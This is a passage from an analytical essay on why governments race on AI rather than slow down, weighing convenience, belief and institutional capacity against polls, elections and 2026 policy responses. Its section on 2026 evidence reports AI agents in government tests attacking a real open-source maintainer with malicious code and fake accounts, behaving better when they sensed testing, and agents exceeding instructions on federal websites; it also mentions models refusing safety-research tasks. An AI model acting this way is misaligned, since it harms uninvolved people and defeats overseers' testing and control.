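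The G7, a group of seven rich democracies, is a more discouraging case. Six of its members have few frontier developers or none, though they may still hope to have them. In 2023 its leaders started the Hiroshima AI Process, which produced a voluntary code of conduct calling on developers to test for dangers including "self-replicating" models. Two years later they issued a Statement on AI for Prosperity, which Kraus found did not contain the word "safety". The main concerns it raised were the load on power grids and the risk that some people would miss out on the technology. Kraus attributes the change partly to deference to Trump and partly to the other members' fear of falling even further behind the United States and China.

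France shows what can happen when that hope becomes realistic. It is a better test than a comparison between countries because its government and legal system stayed the same while its position changed. In 2022 France proposed extending the AI Act to general-purpose models. In spring 2023 French engineers founded Mistral, which raised €105 million that June. By the end of the year France had joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding rules for such models. The three governments argued for self-regulation so that Europe could take part in the "global race of AI". Cédric O, a Mistral co-founder and former minister under President Emmanuel Macron, warned that the cost of complying with the Act could kill the company.

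The wish to protect Mistral, then a new company, was probably part of the reason France changed its position. ChatGPT also appeared between the two positions, which gave French officials new evidence about the technology. But that evidence had made many people elsewhere more worried, including the experts who called for a pause in March 2023, so it is hard to see why it alone would have persuaded France that the same models needed less regulation.

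Mistral signed the Code of Practice in July 2025, including its provisions on loss of control. By then Mistral was well behind the leading American companies, and those provisions were unlikely to stop any model it was about to build.

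## Whether voters want the race, and whether disliked remedies change beliefs

So far, convenience has mostly meant the interests of states and companies. Elected leaders also need votes, and a president might talk about beating China because voters want to beat China, though polls give this idea only limited support. An official who hates the idea of slowing down American companies might also sincerely come to doubt the danger that makes other people want a slowdown. The evidence for this effect comes mainly from small experiments about climate change, and larger studies have since made those results look less certain.

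### What the lead is worth to voters

Most Americans say it matters that the United States leads in AI. For *What Americans think about the global AI race*, Pew Research Center surveyed 3,488 adults from 22 to 28 June 2026 and asked how important it was for the United States to be the world's leader in developing AI. Of those surveyed, 43% said extremely or very important, 34% said somewhat important, and 22% said not too important or not at all important. Republicans chose the top two answers more often than Democrats (54% to 34%), and people aged 65 and over chose them more than twice as often as people under 30.

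RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports results that look stronger. In spring 2025, RAND asked 2,000 Americans to rate the importance of US leadership in AI from 0 (unimportant) to 10 (critical to the national interest). Of these, 37% chose 10, and 72% chose at least 6. The researchers concluded that the public saw winning the race as a top national priority. That goes a little beyond the answers, because respondents never had to say what they would give up for the lead, and someone who rated it 8 might rate clean drinking water 10.

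Change Research, an American polling firm, surveyed 2,702 registered voters from 3 to 7 April 2026. It asked whether they would rather have stricter rules for AI even if this might mean ceding the lead to China, and a majority said yes, according to Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*. Republicans were less keen, but more of them wanted regulation than opposed it, even if it might mean losing the lead. Swartz gives no percentages for this question, so the majority may have been narrow.

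The firm had found much the same in March 2025, when it asked 2,299 voters about stricter rules that might make American companies less competitive globally. A majority in that survey also wanted to keep America's lead and slow China's AI development.

These answers are compatible, because people can rate the lead highly and still choose the rules when forced to pick between them. People can also want chip controls against China and safety tests at home, and a government could adopt both. Some may doubt that the United States is ahead. In Pew's survey, 36% thought China was more advanced in AI and 12% thought the United States was.

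Still, giving up the lead while China races on is odd, because in the two-state illustration a state does better by holding back alone only if *L*, the value of getting ahead, is below 1. Perhaps these voters do value the lead that little. More likely, they were thinking of harms that American rules can prevent whatever China does, such as scams or leaks of personal data. In that case, their answers are weak evidence of whether they would hold back to avoid losing control of AI.

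A poll by the AP-NORC Center, which the Associated Press runs with a research institute at the University of Chicago, comes closer to that question. The center interviewed 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September 2026, two weeks after Trump rejected a slowdown. Of those interviewed, 64% said AI was developing too fast, including 54% of Republicans, and 8% said too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). The center also asked people how important several goals for government policy were. About eight in ten called keeping AI under human control extremely or very important, while slightly under half said the same of competing with China (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

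Human control is easy to support when the question includes no trade-off, and the majority shrinks when there is one. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) quotes a Politico poll from the same month in which 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. Yet respondents were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind to reduce that risk. Trump's voters were especially likely to prioritize keeping the lead.

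The results may differ because Politico asked about slowing down and Change Research asked about stricter rules. Like politicians, voters seem to accept audits and tests more easily than limits on the pace of development.

Support for caution can depend on the reason given for it. In June 2024 the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for slower development, surveyed 1,040 Americans, and TIME published the results. In both parties, 75% preferred "a careful controlled approach" to moving as fast as possible. But the question described the careful approach as a way to keep dangerous tools from terrorists and foreign adversaries. Respondents were accepting limits on American companies as protection against misuse, so the result is poor evidence of what they would accept to prevent loss of control.

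Surveys in other countries also suggest that public opinion and policy are only loosely connected. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares seven countries and finds the strongest support for regulating AI in China, Britain and the United States, with somewhat less in Germany. Germany is subject to the EU's strict rules on frontier models, while Britain and the United States have no national law that binds frontier developers. Support may be lower in Germany because AI is already regulated there.

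Fear of AI does not always reduce support for it. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, asked about six military uses of AI. People who saw greater risks in AI were more supportive of these uses, contrary to what the researchers expected. Some may have wanted their own army to have such a dangerous technology before an enemy did, but the survey cannot confirm this because it shows only a correlation between perceived risk and support.

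### AI in the November midterms

In *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, Trahan (2026) treats the Democratic victory in the midterms as a mandate to regulate AI. She is a Democratic congresswoman from Massachusetts and a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill on frontier models. After the election, she said she was updating the bill to let the government pause a model when its developer had not adequately addressed a catastrophic risk.

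Few voters saw AI as the deciding issue, though. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) cites a New York Times/Siena poll from October in which less than 0.5% named AI or data centres as the most important issue for their vote, compared with 22% for the economy. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) cites an NBC exit poll in which 56% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor. The figures differ because the October poll let people name any single issue, while the exit poll asked about AI directly. *AISN #85* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) notes that more voters cited corruption, the cost of living and the war with Iran than AI.

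Voters' views were clearest on data centres. They voted against the industry on 40 of 41 ballot measures, according to Stan (2026) in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Newton (2026) reports in *The AI backlash needs a plan* that Gina Hinojosa unseated Texas Governor Greg Abbott after campaigning for an immediate moratorium on new data centres.

Probably few of these people were voting out of concern about loss of control. Hashim and colleagues think AI mattered mainly because it added to worries about corruption, lost jobs and electricity bills. One campaign advertisement in Montana showed the safety researcher Paul Christiano warning that AI might cause human extinction, but Democratic campaigns more often attacked Republicans over tax breaks for data centres.

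Still, a local ban on data centres is a form of self-restraint, and it could slow American AI more than an audit would. Voters worried about their electricity bills may have done more to slow the race than anyone in Washington concerned about superintelligence. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, quotes the bank Goldman Sachs, which warned the morning after the election that short-term moratoria could affect about 45% of planned growth in American data centre capacity.

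#### What the money bought

The election also tested groups that fund candidates because of their views on AI. Leading the Future, which OpenAI's president and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz help fund, wants light regulation and a single set of national rules. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. The most Leading the Future spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million, on a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina who lost. Tomorrow Together, a smaller group that favours regulation, spent money in six races, and its candidates won all of them.

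Groups that wanted stronger rules outspent their opponents, by $44.4 million to $27.9 million in Gage's count. Stan reports that most Republicans with AI money lost, whichever side it came from, so the swing to the Democrats probably mattered more than any candidate's position on AI. Groups can also improve their record by choosing easy races. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that the cryptocurrency industry's main group won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones.

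Public First also lost a race in June. It spent about $15 million supporting Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act, in a Democratic primary for Congress, and Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result does not show that voters rejected AI safety.

At the least, the results show that candidates could favour regulation without voters punishing them for helping China. Trahan goes further, saying the argument about China "has also been debunked" because California has had its frontier AI law since January and is still home to many of the world's top AI companies. But that law hardly slows anyone down. Its first year is good evidence that America can keep its lead while companies publish safety plans, but it isn't evidence of what a limit on training would do.

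### Why a leader might race without a public demand for it

A president who refuses to slow down is therefore probably not just doing what the country wants. He may be thinking of his supporters, who care more about the lead. But even most Republicans told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast.

Since so few people decide their vote on AI, he can also ignore the majority without losing many votes. Donors, chip makers and his own enthusiasm for winning the AI race then matter more.

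Fear of being blamed for losing the race could also influence a president. When RAND asked how concerned people would be if China became the world leader in AI, 38% chose the highest level of concern. Even if every poll showed a majority for caution, voters might still punish a president who lost the race. An opponent could point to a Chinese model at the top of the rankings, while a president who had prevented a catastrophe would have no visible result to point to.

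But the electoral explanation applies to only some countries. Xi Jinping faces no competitive election, so votes cannot explain why China is unwilling to slow its own companies.

#### Can leaders create the demand?

Voters may also want a race because leaders tell them that one is under way. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe tested such messages years before ChatGPT, in a survey experiment that they published in 2019. As *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, a chapter of their report, explains, they told all respondents that leading analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning between the United States and China. Some respondents got no further message. The others read one of three short news articles:

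- A nationalist article urged heavy investment to stay ahead of China and quoted a senior official of the National Security Council.
- An article on the risks of an arms race warned that it could lead to a catastrophic war and quoted Elon Musk.
- An article on common humanity gave the same warning, but quoted the physicist Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

Respondents then said whether the United States should invest more in military AI, even if that made the arms race worse, and whether it should work hard to cooperate with China, even if that meant giving up some advantages. On average they weakly agreed with both. The two answers were almost uncorrelated (−0.05), so people who wanted more military AI were about as likely as anyone else to want cooperation.

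The nationalist article did little to change these views, which is some evidence against the idea that leaders can easily talk voters into a race. The only clear effect came from the article quoting Musk, which lowered agreement with military investment by 27%. The Hawking article, which gave the same warning about war, did not have this effect. Three articles and two questions make six comparisons, and at the usual 5% threshold, six independent comparisons have about a one-in-four chance of producing at least one false positive. It would take another experiment to show that the Musk article lowers support for military investment. All three articles were about military competition and war, so the experiment did not test a warning that a country could lose control of its own AI.

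### Doubting a problem because of its remedy

Solution aversion is the tendency to doubt a problem when one dislikes its usual remedy. In *Solution Aversion*, Campbell and Kay (2014) used the idea to try to explain why Republicans are more sceptical about climate change than Democrats. Perhaps many Republicans were bothered less by the warming itself than by the government regulation proposed to stop it.

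In one experiment, Republicans and Democrats read a forecast that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees in the 21st century, then evaluated a policy for dealing with it. Some evaluated a carbon tax or another kind of government regulation, while others evaluated a policy that relied on the free market, for example through new green technology. Everyone read the same forecast, so the remedy should not have affected whether they believed it.

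Duke University's *Denying Problems When We Don't Like the Solutions* (2014) reports that 22% of Republicans who had read about regulation believed temperatures would rise by at least the amount in the statement, compared with 55% of those who had read about the free market. Democrats' beliefs did not depend on which policy they had read about.

Campbell and Kay also found the effect among liberals. In a study of violent home break-ins, supporters of gun control were more likely to play down how often the break-ins happened when the proposed remedy was looser gun laws. So an environmentalist who distrusts technology companies might be too quick to believe in loss of control, and an oil executive too slow.

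The experiments were small, with between 120 and 188 participants each, and the climate experiment divided its participants by both party and policy. If 30 Republicans read about each policy, the 33-point difference would have a margin of error of about 23 points, so the true effect could be anything from 10 to 56 points. Campbell and Kay said that larger samples would give a clearer picture.

#### What larger studies found

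*A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* (Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2026) tested the ten most-cited strategies for communicating about climate change on 13,544 participants. Six changed several attitudes, but only by 1 to 4 percentage points. Their effects differed little between the parties, whereas solution aversion predicts that a free-market remedy will mainly affect Republicans. Campbell and Kay both co-wrote the megastudy, so the ten strategies probably included theirs. If so, the effect of solution aversion is likely to be far smaller than 33 points, although the study measured environmental attitudes in general and not only belief in a temperature forecast.

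Stoetzer and Zimmermann (2024), in *A representative survey experiment of motivated climate change denial*, tested whether 4,000 American adults engaged in motivated reasoning about climate change, meaning that they believed what suited them. Contrary to their hypotheses, they found no evidence that people did. They had submitted their design to the journal before they had any results, which made it harder to leave a disappointing result unpublished. They studied motivated reasoning more broadly than Campbell and Kay did, so their finding does not refute the 2014 result, but it is a reason not to rely heavily on that result.

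### From climate to AI officials

Applying solution aversion to AI policy means assuming that officials react like participants in a short survey. Officials have classified briefings, expert staff and months to think, all of which might correct a first reaction. They also have careers and public positions to defend, which might strengthen it. The survey participants may not even have changed their beliefs, since a Republican who rejects a temperature forecast after reading about a carbon tax may just be objecting to the tax.

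The dislike also has a different source. The Republicans in Campbell and Kay's 2014 experiments disliked regulation on principle, but the Trump administration has been willing to tell private companies where they may sell chips. If its officials dislike limits on training, that is probably at least partly because the limits would help China, whereas participants in the experiments had no rival to worry about.

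Motivated reasoning may be easier about AI than about climate change. The scientific consensus that people are warming the planet is strong, but experts disagree widely about the risk of losing control of AI. An official who wants to believe that this risk is negligible can therefore find a distinguished computer scientist who agrees.

There is some evidence about politicians, but only local ones. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) surveyed elected officials of American counties, towns and cities, 524 in 2022 and 504 in 2023. The share who thought AI should be regulated rose from 56% to 74% after the release of ChatGPT, and from 43% to 68% among Republicans.

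Democrats and Republicans in this survey held similar views about most of AI's risks and benefits, but Democrats were more supportive of regulating it. This is some evidence against solution aversion, because if disliking regulation made officials doubt the risks, Republicans should have seen fewer of them. Many Republican officials seem to have accepted the risks and still disliked the remedies. But the survey questions were mainly about issues such as surveillance, misinformation and jobs, and local officials such as county commissioners don't have to decide whether America should slow down AI development.

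No experiment seems to have tested whether framing AI as a race, or attaching a different remedy to the same risk, changes the beliefs of national officials or legislators. A simple experiment could test the effect of the remedy. Researchers could give congressional staff the same account of the July attack on Hugging Face, then give half of them a proposal to limit the training of new models and the other half a proposal to fund alignment research, and ask them all how likely a worse incident was. If the staff who read about training limits gave lower estimates, the remedy would be affecting their beliefs about the risk.

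### Sincere and convenient at once

Even a modest effect would complicate the choice between convenience and belief, because convenience could change what officials believe. Suppose an official values the lead at *L* = 10 and, on the evidence alone, would put the chance of catastrophe at 20% if both states race. In the two-state illustration, he would hold back if he trusted the rival to do the same. But because he hates the idea of giving up the lead, he finds the sceptics a little more persuasive and estimates the chance at 10% instead, which is low enough for him to race whatever the rival does.

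If asked why he refused to slow down, this official would say that the danger was exaggerated, and he would mean it. He would write the same in his private notes. An investigator who found them would conclude that this belief explained his decision, although the official would have believed something else if slowing down had meant giving up less.

Whether his wishful thinking changes his decision depends on the size of *L*. With *L* = 20, he would race at either estimate, so it would change only what he said about the risk.

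## Testing convenience against belief as the explanation

Asking officials why they acted does little to distinguish convenience from belief, because an official who has persuaded himself that a danger isn't real gives the same reasons as one who never believed in it. The dates of their actions are more useful. Strong evidence about misuse and about loss of control arrived at different times, and one can check whether governments acted before the evidence for each risk, after it or not at all.

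### Three explanations and where they disagree

If a government acts on convenience, we would expect it to act against misuse before there is strong evidence of the danger, because the remedy is worth having anyway. We would also expect it to put few binding limits on its own developers to prevent loss of control, even once the evidence for that danger is strong. If it acts on its beliefs, we would expect it to respond to evidence about either danger.

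A third possible explanation is institutional capacity, since states may act where an agency already has the staff and legal powers to do so. BIS can stop a chip sale with a rule or a letter, but no American agency has a clear power to order a company to stop training a model. Even a president who was very worried about loss of control might need Congress to pass a law before he could do much about it, though he could already do a great deal about misuse.

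Just after a shock, a government that lacks the power to act behaves the same way as one that finds restraint inconvenient. They behave differently when someone offers them a power they lack. A government held back only by the lack of that power should accept it, while one that finds restraint inconvenient should refuse, or accept a version too weak to slow anyone down.

Convenience also partly explains capacity. The United States can easily keep technology from foreigners because its earlier governments wanted to keep it from their rivals.

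### Misuse: one measure before the evidence and one after

The chip controls of 7 October 2022 came before most of the evidence that AI models help attackers, as the convenience explanation predicts. OpenAI had not yet released ChatGPT, and Anthropic detected the Chinese espionage campaign that Chhabra described to the Senate almost three years after the controls.

But the officials of 2022 were worried about an army with supercomputers, and they may have had good secret evidence for that worry, though outsiders cannot check. The date counts against the belief explanation only if "misuse" means attacks that frontier models make possible.

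The H200 decision is harder to reconcile with belief. The government relaxed its main measure against misuse just after the Senate had heard about the espionage campaign. A lack of capacity does not explain the decision either, since BIS already had the power to keep refusing.

In 2026, however, action did follow evidence. In April Anthropic held back Mythos Preview because of its skill at finding software flaws, and a sudden rise in Firefox repairs gave officials evidence of that skill beyond the company's own claims. Within about two months Washington had agreed to safety talks with Beijing, issued the June executive order and sent Anthropic the letter that took Fable 5 off the market. TechTarget's *MIT study warns of major AI risk* notes that one of the most significant government actions on AI so far came only after a cybersecurity scare.

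Even so, this strong evidence of possible misuse led to few lasting limits on American developers. The testing in the June order was voluntary, and the letter's restrictions lasted 18 days. This modest record, not strict regulation, is the right baseline for judging how little Washington did about loss of control.

### Loss of control: the evidence of 2026

Before the summer, the official evidence about loss of control was thin and partly reassuring. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants inside an AI company. They found no confirmed sabotage, although two Claude models often refused to help with some of the work. Someone who read this in the spring could reasonably have put misuse first.

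On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a similar incident at a government institute. On 28 July, UK AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving the institute's research systems. The institute was running a routine test of how useful models would be for cyberattacks, and had given AI agents access to the open internet and disabled some of their safety filters. Some of the agents had taken sustained action against real people and organisations without anyone's permission.

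*UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that the institute reviewed 122 test runs with seven models and found 19 cases of unsanctioned behaviour. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute found no resulting harm.

In October AISI published an investigation into why Mythos 5 had done this. One innocent explanation was that the model mistook the project for part of the exercise. But when researchers replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person, it attacked just as often. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also remarked more often that they were being tested, so it is unclear how much better they would behave in a real situation.

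Both July incidents happened during hacking tests, and a sceptic could object that ordinary users do not switch off the safety filters and ask for an attack. Evidence about more ordinary work came in September. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that OpenAI was reviewing several incidents from the summer in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching federal websites. At the Department of Education, agents found developer keys that gave access to government data, but they gathered only public information. At the Securities and Exchange Commission, they found public information and posted it elsewhere on the internet without being asked. Transluce, an organisation that evaluates AI, said agents that seemed to be OpenAI's had also tried and failed to hack an Education Department website. OpenAI had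 not confirmed this.

These harms were small, but they led OpenAI to warn the agencies and pause the training of its latest models until 1 October. It was the company's second halt in three months.

The summer's evidence concerned things that models had actually done to a company, a software project and the US government's own websites, whereas the April evidence about Mythos Preview concerned what a model could do in the wrong hands. But it is easy to see how criminals would use a tool that finds software flaws. It takes a longer argument to show how a misbehaving agent could lead to a catastrophe, and officials could reasonably doubt some of its steps.

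### What governments did next

Some American legislators responded within days. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI模型失控引白宫关注，国会议员提出AI紧急关停法案* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Reuters, describes two bills and a proposal:

- Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill to let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to shut down models that endanger lives or the economy. It covers "loss-of-control scenarios", in which a model takes dangerous actions that its developer did not expect.
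- Six House members from both parties proposed compulsory safety audits for the most powerful models. The Commerce Department would accredit the auditors and create a post to oversee AI safety.
- Senator Mark Warner wanted companies to submit their most powerful models to the NSA before release. He had asked for this before OpenAI's disclosure, and afterwards he cited the incident in support.

The speed suggests that some legislators from both parties were reacting to the evidence. The proposals also fit the capacity explanation, because each gives the job to an existing department or agency.

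By early December, four and a half months after OpenAI's disclosure, Congress had passed none of them. This proves little, because Congress is slow even when nobody objects. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) found several AI provisions that took more than a year to become law, including one on flood forecasting research that took 664 days.

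The president can act faster than Congress. His technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, received a briefing on the Hugging Face attack within two days of its disclosure, and the White House said he was monitoring the situation. In September, Trump refused to slow developers down and signed the voluntary accord.

| New evidence | Next step in Washington | Binding on American developers? |
|---|---|---|
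| September 2025: Chinese hackers use Claude Code | December 2025: Trump allows H200 sales to China | No, and it loosens a control on chip makers |
| April 2026: Mythos Preview finds many software flaws | June 2026: executive order, then the letter to Anthropic | The order is voluntary; the letter binds one company for 18 days |
| July 2026: OpenAI's models attack Hugging Face | A briefing and several bills within days | No |
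| September 2026: OpenAI discloses what its agents did on federal websites | 29 September: the White House accord | No |

The table lists what happened after each piece of evidence, but not every event was a response to that evidence. The accord, for example, followed weeks of public argument about Amodei's proposal.

#### Was Washington short of powers?

In 2023 President Biden issued an executive order that required the developers of very large models to report on their training and test results. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) compares this to ordinary requirements in the aviation and drug industries. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025. The evidence about loss of control was thin then, so he could sincerely have thought the reporting requirement unnecessary. But Biden had imposed it without waiting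 for a new law, so after July 2026 Trump could at least have tried to bring it back.

A lack of capacity is an unlikely explanation for this, and national rivalry is not a very good one either, since writing a report hardly slows a company down. A general dislike of regulation fits better. On the day of the accord, Vice President Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies rather than regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). An administration with that preference might have refused to regulate AI even if China had no AI industry.

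The history of the government's testing centre, CAISI, supports the same conclusion. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, although the centre is an independent division of the Commerce Department. If the administration's problem were a shortage of capacity, one would expect it to give its testers more powers and staff. Reporting to the White House might give them more influence, but it also makes it easier for politicians to pressure them.

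#### London, Brussels and Beijing

UK AISI changed how it runs its tests and said in August that the incident pointed to "a shift in the risk landscape". MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026) reports the institute as saying that harm could come from agents that exceed their authority as well as from deliberate misuse. This was unusually direct for a body that the government had renamed the year before to emphasise security. The institute did what it had the power to do, but British ministers still did not introduce a law that would bind developers.

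The European Union wrote its rules on loss of control before the July incidents, and it was coincidence that it could start enforcing them a few days afterward. If acting before there is strong evidence suggests convenience when the United States bans chips, it should also suggest convenience when the EU regulates American models. But if a government can sincerely take precautions before the evidence is in, the early date of the chip controls is weaker evidence of convenience too.

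China issued its strongest official warning four months after the Hugging Face attack, but the warning came with no new limits on Chinese developers. Officials clearly could impose such limits, since they already decide which chatbots companies may offer to the public.

### What the documents emphasise

Several researchers have counted what appears in official documents instead of examining a handful of incidents. This method covers many more decisions but gives less insight into each.

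#### A thousand documents

The largest count uses an archive of AI laws, bills and standards kept by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Researchers at MIT had a language model score how well each of more than 1,000 of these documents covers 24 risks. CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* says they chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 after comparing five models with six human reviewers on six documents. Six documents is a small test, and MIT AI Risk Initiative's *MIT AI Governance Map* says a systematic check of the results is still under way.

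The five risks that come up in the most documents are security flaws in AI systems, governance failure, unreliable performance, loss of privacy and lack of transparency. Neither misuse nor loss of control is among the top five or the bottom five. The MIT AI Risk Initiative warns that the model tends to identify risks where a document only uses governance language. It also found that the model misapplies the "governance failure" category, so that category's high rank means little.

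Hung and colleagues give exact figures for one part of the archive, 684 US federal documents from January 2020 to 20 January 2026. A document counts as mentioning a risk if it names the risk in a few sentences. Good coverage requires a description of specific measures, usually in at least a paragraph.

| Risk | Documents that mention it | Documents with good coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 112 (16%) | 48 |
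| AI with dangerous capabilities | 123 (18%) | 40 |
| AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human ones | 38 (6%) | 10 |
| Risks from several AI agents interacting | 9 (1%) | 1 |

Federal documents therefore mention misuse about three times as often as AI pursuing its own goals, and cover it well nearly five times as often. The true gap may be larger, because an appendix to the paper swaps the definitions of fraud and cyberattacks. If the counts are swapped too, 160 documents mention misuse and 62 cover it well. The gap may also be smaller, because the "dangerous capabilities" category includes harm from misaligned AI as well as from malicious people. The last row is striking in hindsight, since Amodei described the attackers of Hugging Face as a swarm of agents.

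The gap alone does not distinguish between the explanations, because before 2026 the evidence for misuse was also better. A comparison with researchers is more informative. Slattery and colleagues used the same categories to catalogue classifications of AI risk, and found that misuse and loss of control come up almost equally often. Part of the difference arises because a classification is supposed to be complete, while a bill usually deals with one problem. The rest could reflect convenience, capacity or a sincere disagreement with the researchers.

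Hung and colleagues lean towards the capacity explanation. They find that risks in established regulatory categories, such as privacy, tend to get more attention and detail, and that gaps tend to occur where harms are complex or nobody is clearly responsible. But loss of control has an obvious responsible party, the developer. Finance also fits this explanation poorly. It has powerful regulators, and experts consider it extremely vulnerable to most AI risks, yet only 93 of the 684 documents mention it. Existing financial law may cover some of these risks, but the archive leaves out laws that are not about AI.

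The count also gives a failed bill the same weight as a major executive order, and it leaves out secret documents. It ends before Mythos Preview and the Hugging Face attack, so it cannot show whether officials changed their minds in 2026.

#### Twenty-five speeches and reports

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells read fewer texts more closely. They chose 25 American statements and reports by government bodies, technical experts and the press, labeled passages with terms such as "regulation" or "militarization", and counted the labels. Some texts named an enemy and called for urgent, exceptional measures, while others described a danger to manage through precautions and rules.

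In a 2019 report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the president and Congress, 10.7% of the labels concerned militarization and 3.3% concerned regulation. In Biden's 2023 order, 1.6% concerned militarization and 20.3% concerned regulation. The commission's report mentioned China 696 times.

They conclude that an institution's mandate shapes how it describes AI. They also considered whether the party in power explains the difference, since most of the texts about enemies date from Trump's first term, but found the evidence inconclusive. One of Trump's orders, from 2020, did not fit the pattern.

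If they are right, the capacity explanation applies to words as well as actions, because the government's description of the danger depends on which agency gets the job. But their clearest comparison is between only two documents, written four years apart, with the release of ChatGPT in between. Their distinction also differs from the one between misuse and loss of control. Biden's order used the calm language of regulation to deal with biological and cyber dangers, which are largely misuse, so a government can worry about misuse without talking much about an enemy.

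Choosing which institution deals with AI is also a political decision. If institutions' mandates shape how they frame AI, Trump made his government more likely to see it in terms of foreign threats when he gave intelligence chiefs the main roles under the June order and the accord.

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells warn against inferring motives from effects, because a measure adopted for competitive reasons can still protect the whole world. For example, the US government might make its companies guard model weights only to keep the weights from China, but the rule would also keep them from terrorists everywhere.

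#### Twenty-one frameworks

One study appears to contradict the thesis. In *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern*, Franklin (2026) scored 21 prominent laws, declarations and company policies on 29 risks. A document scored 0 if it did not mention a risk, 1 if it only mentioned it, 2 if it set out specific measures, and 3 if those measures were also enforceable. Of eight groups of risks, "alignment and control" had the highest average score, 1.04, while "security and conflict" averaged 0.73.

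Loss of control comes first mostly because companies wrote some of the documents, so its rank is compatible with governments neglecting it because it is inconvenient. The safety policies of Anthropic and Google DeepMind score 2.3 on alignment and control, the highest score for any document on any group of risks. Companies have good reason to write about this problem, since they already study it and nobody can enforce their policies.

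But the pattern extends beyond companies. The EU's AI Act, the best-known binding law on AI, places more emphasis on alignment and control (a score of 1.3) than on security and conflict (0.5). This supports the belief explanation for Europe, or at least shows that loss of control is not too vague or speculative to put into law.

Only 2% of the scores averaged by risk group reach the level of enforceable measures, and nearly all of these belong to the EU's AI Act and Digital Services Act. Outside Europe, the high average for alignment and control therefore consists of words and voluntary promises, which is compatible with the thesis. Franklin concludes that governance follows institutional capability rather than the size of the risk, because authors write about what they already have the tools to do.

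One person chose these documents, partly for their relevance to frontier AI, and scored them. A different selection could change the ranking. The documents Franklin names do not include export controls. Adding the chip export rules, which carry penalties, would presumably raise the security average.

### What officials say they believe

Officials' statements that they do not believe in loss of control deserve some weight, because politicians are often sincerely sceptical of predictions on which experts disagree. But Trump's statements were inconsistent. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO calls for AI pacing* (2026) reports that on his way back from Ireland in mid-September, at about the time he called the warnings a hoax, he insisted that he was not playing down the risk.

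Nobody can read his mind, but there are a few indirect signs of whether someone's disbelief depends on what is convenient for him.

One test is whether Trump applies the same standard of evidence to misuse and loss of control. In April the administration accepted a demonstration of Mythos Preview's capabilities as grounds for action. In September, two months after a model had attacked a real company, Trump spoke of "things that won't happen".

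Another way to tell is whether Trump looks for information that could prove him wrong. In June it was reasonable for the executive order to leave out any test of whether models disobey. After the summer, a government that honestly thought the danger was small could easily have checked by adding one. The dialogue and incident channel that Trump agreed with China count in his favour, since both could bring him unwelcome news.

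The reason Trump chooses to give also matters. Condon reports that after the disclosures about federal websites, Trump again ruled out "putting on brakes", explaining that the United States was leading China by a lot and would keep it that way. Someone who simply thinks a danger is imaginary does not need the lead as a reason. His government's website, *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, likewise opens with the statement that America is in a race for super intelligence and intends to win it.

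These signs suggest that the wish to keep the lead influenced Trump's judgement of the risk. They cannot show whether he was aware of this influence, since solution aversion could produce the same signs in an honest person.

For predicting policy, his awareness may matter less than whether better evidence would change his mind. If an official disbelieves in a danger because he has seen little evidence, the next incident should worry him more. But if his reason is that the remedy would mean giving up the lead, he will probably find a way to dismiss the next incident too, as long as he values the lead as highly as before.

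### Which explanation fits which decision

The ratings below are rough judgements of how much each explanation contributes.

| Decision | Convenience | Belief | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip controls, October 2022 | Much | Some | Some |
| H200 sales, December 2025 | Much | Little | None |
| EU rules on loss of control, 2025 | Some | Much | Some |
| Executive order, 2 June 2026 | Some | Much | Some |
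| Letter to Anthropic, 12 June 2026 | Little | Much | Much |
| UK AISI's new test protocols, August 2026 | Little | Much | Much |
| Refusal to slow developers, September 2026 | Much | Some | Little |

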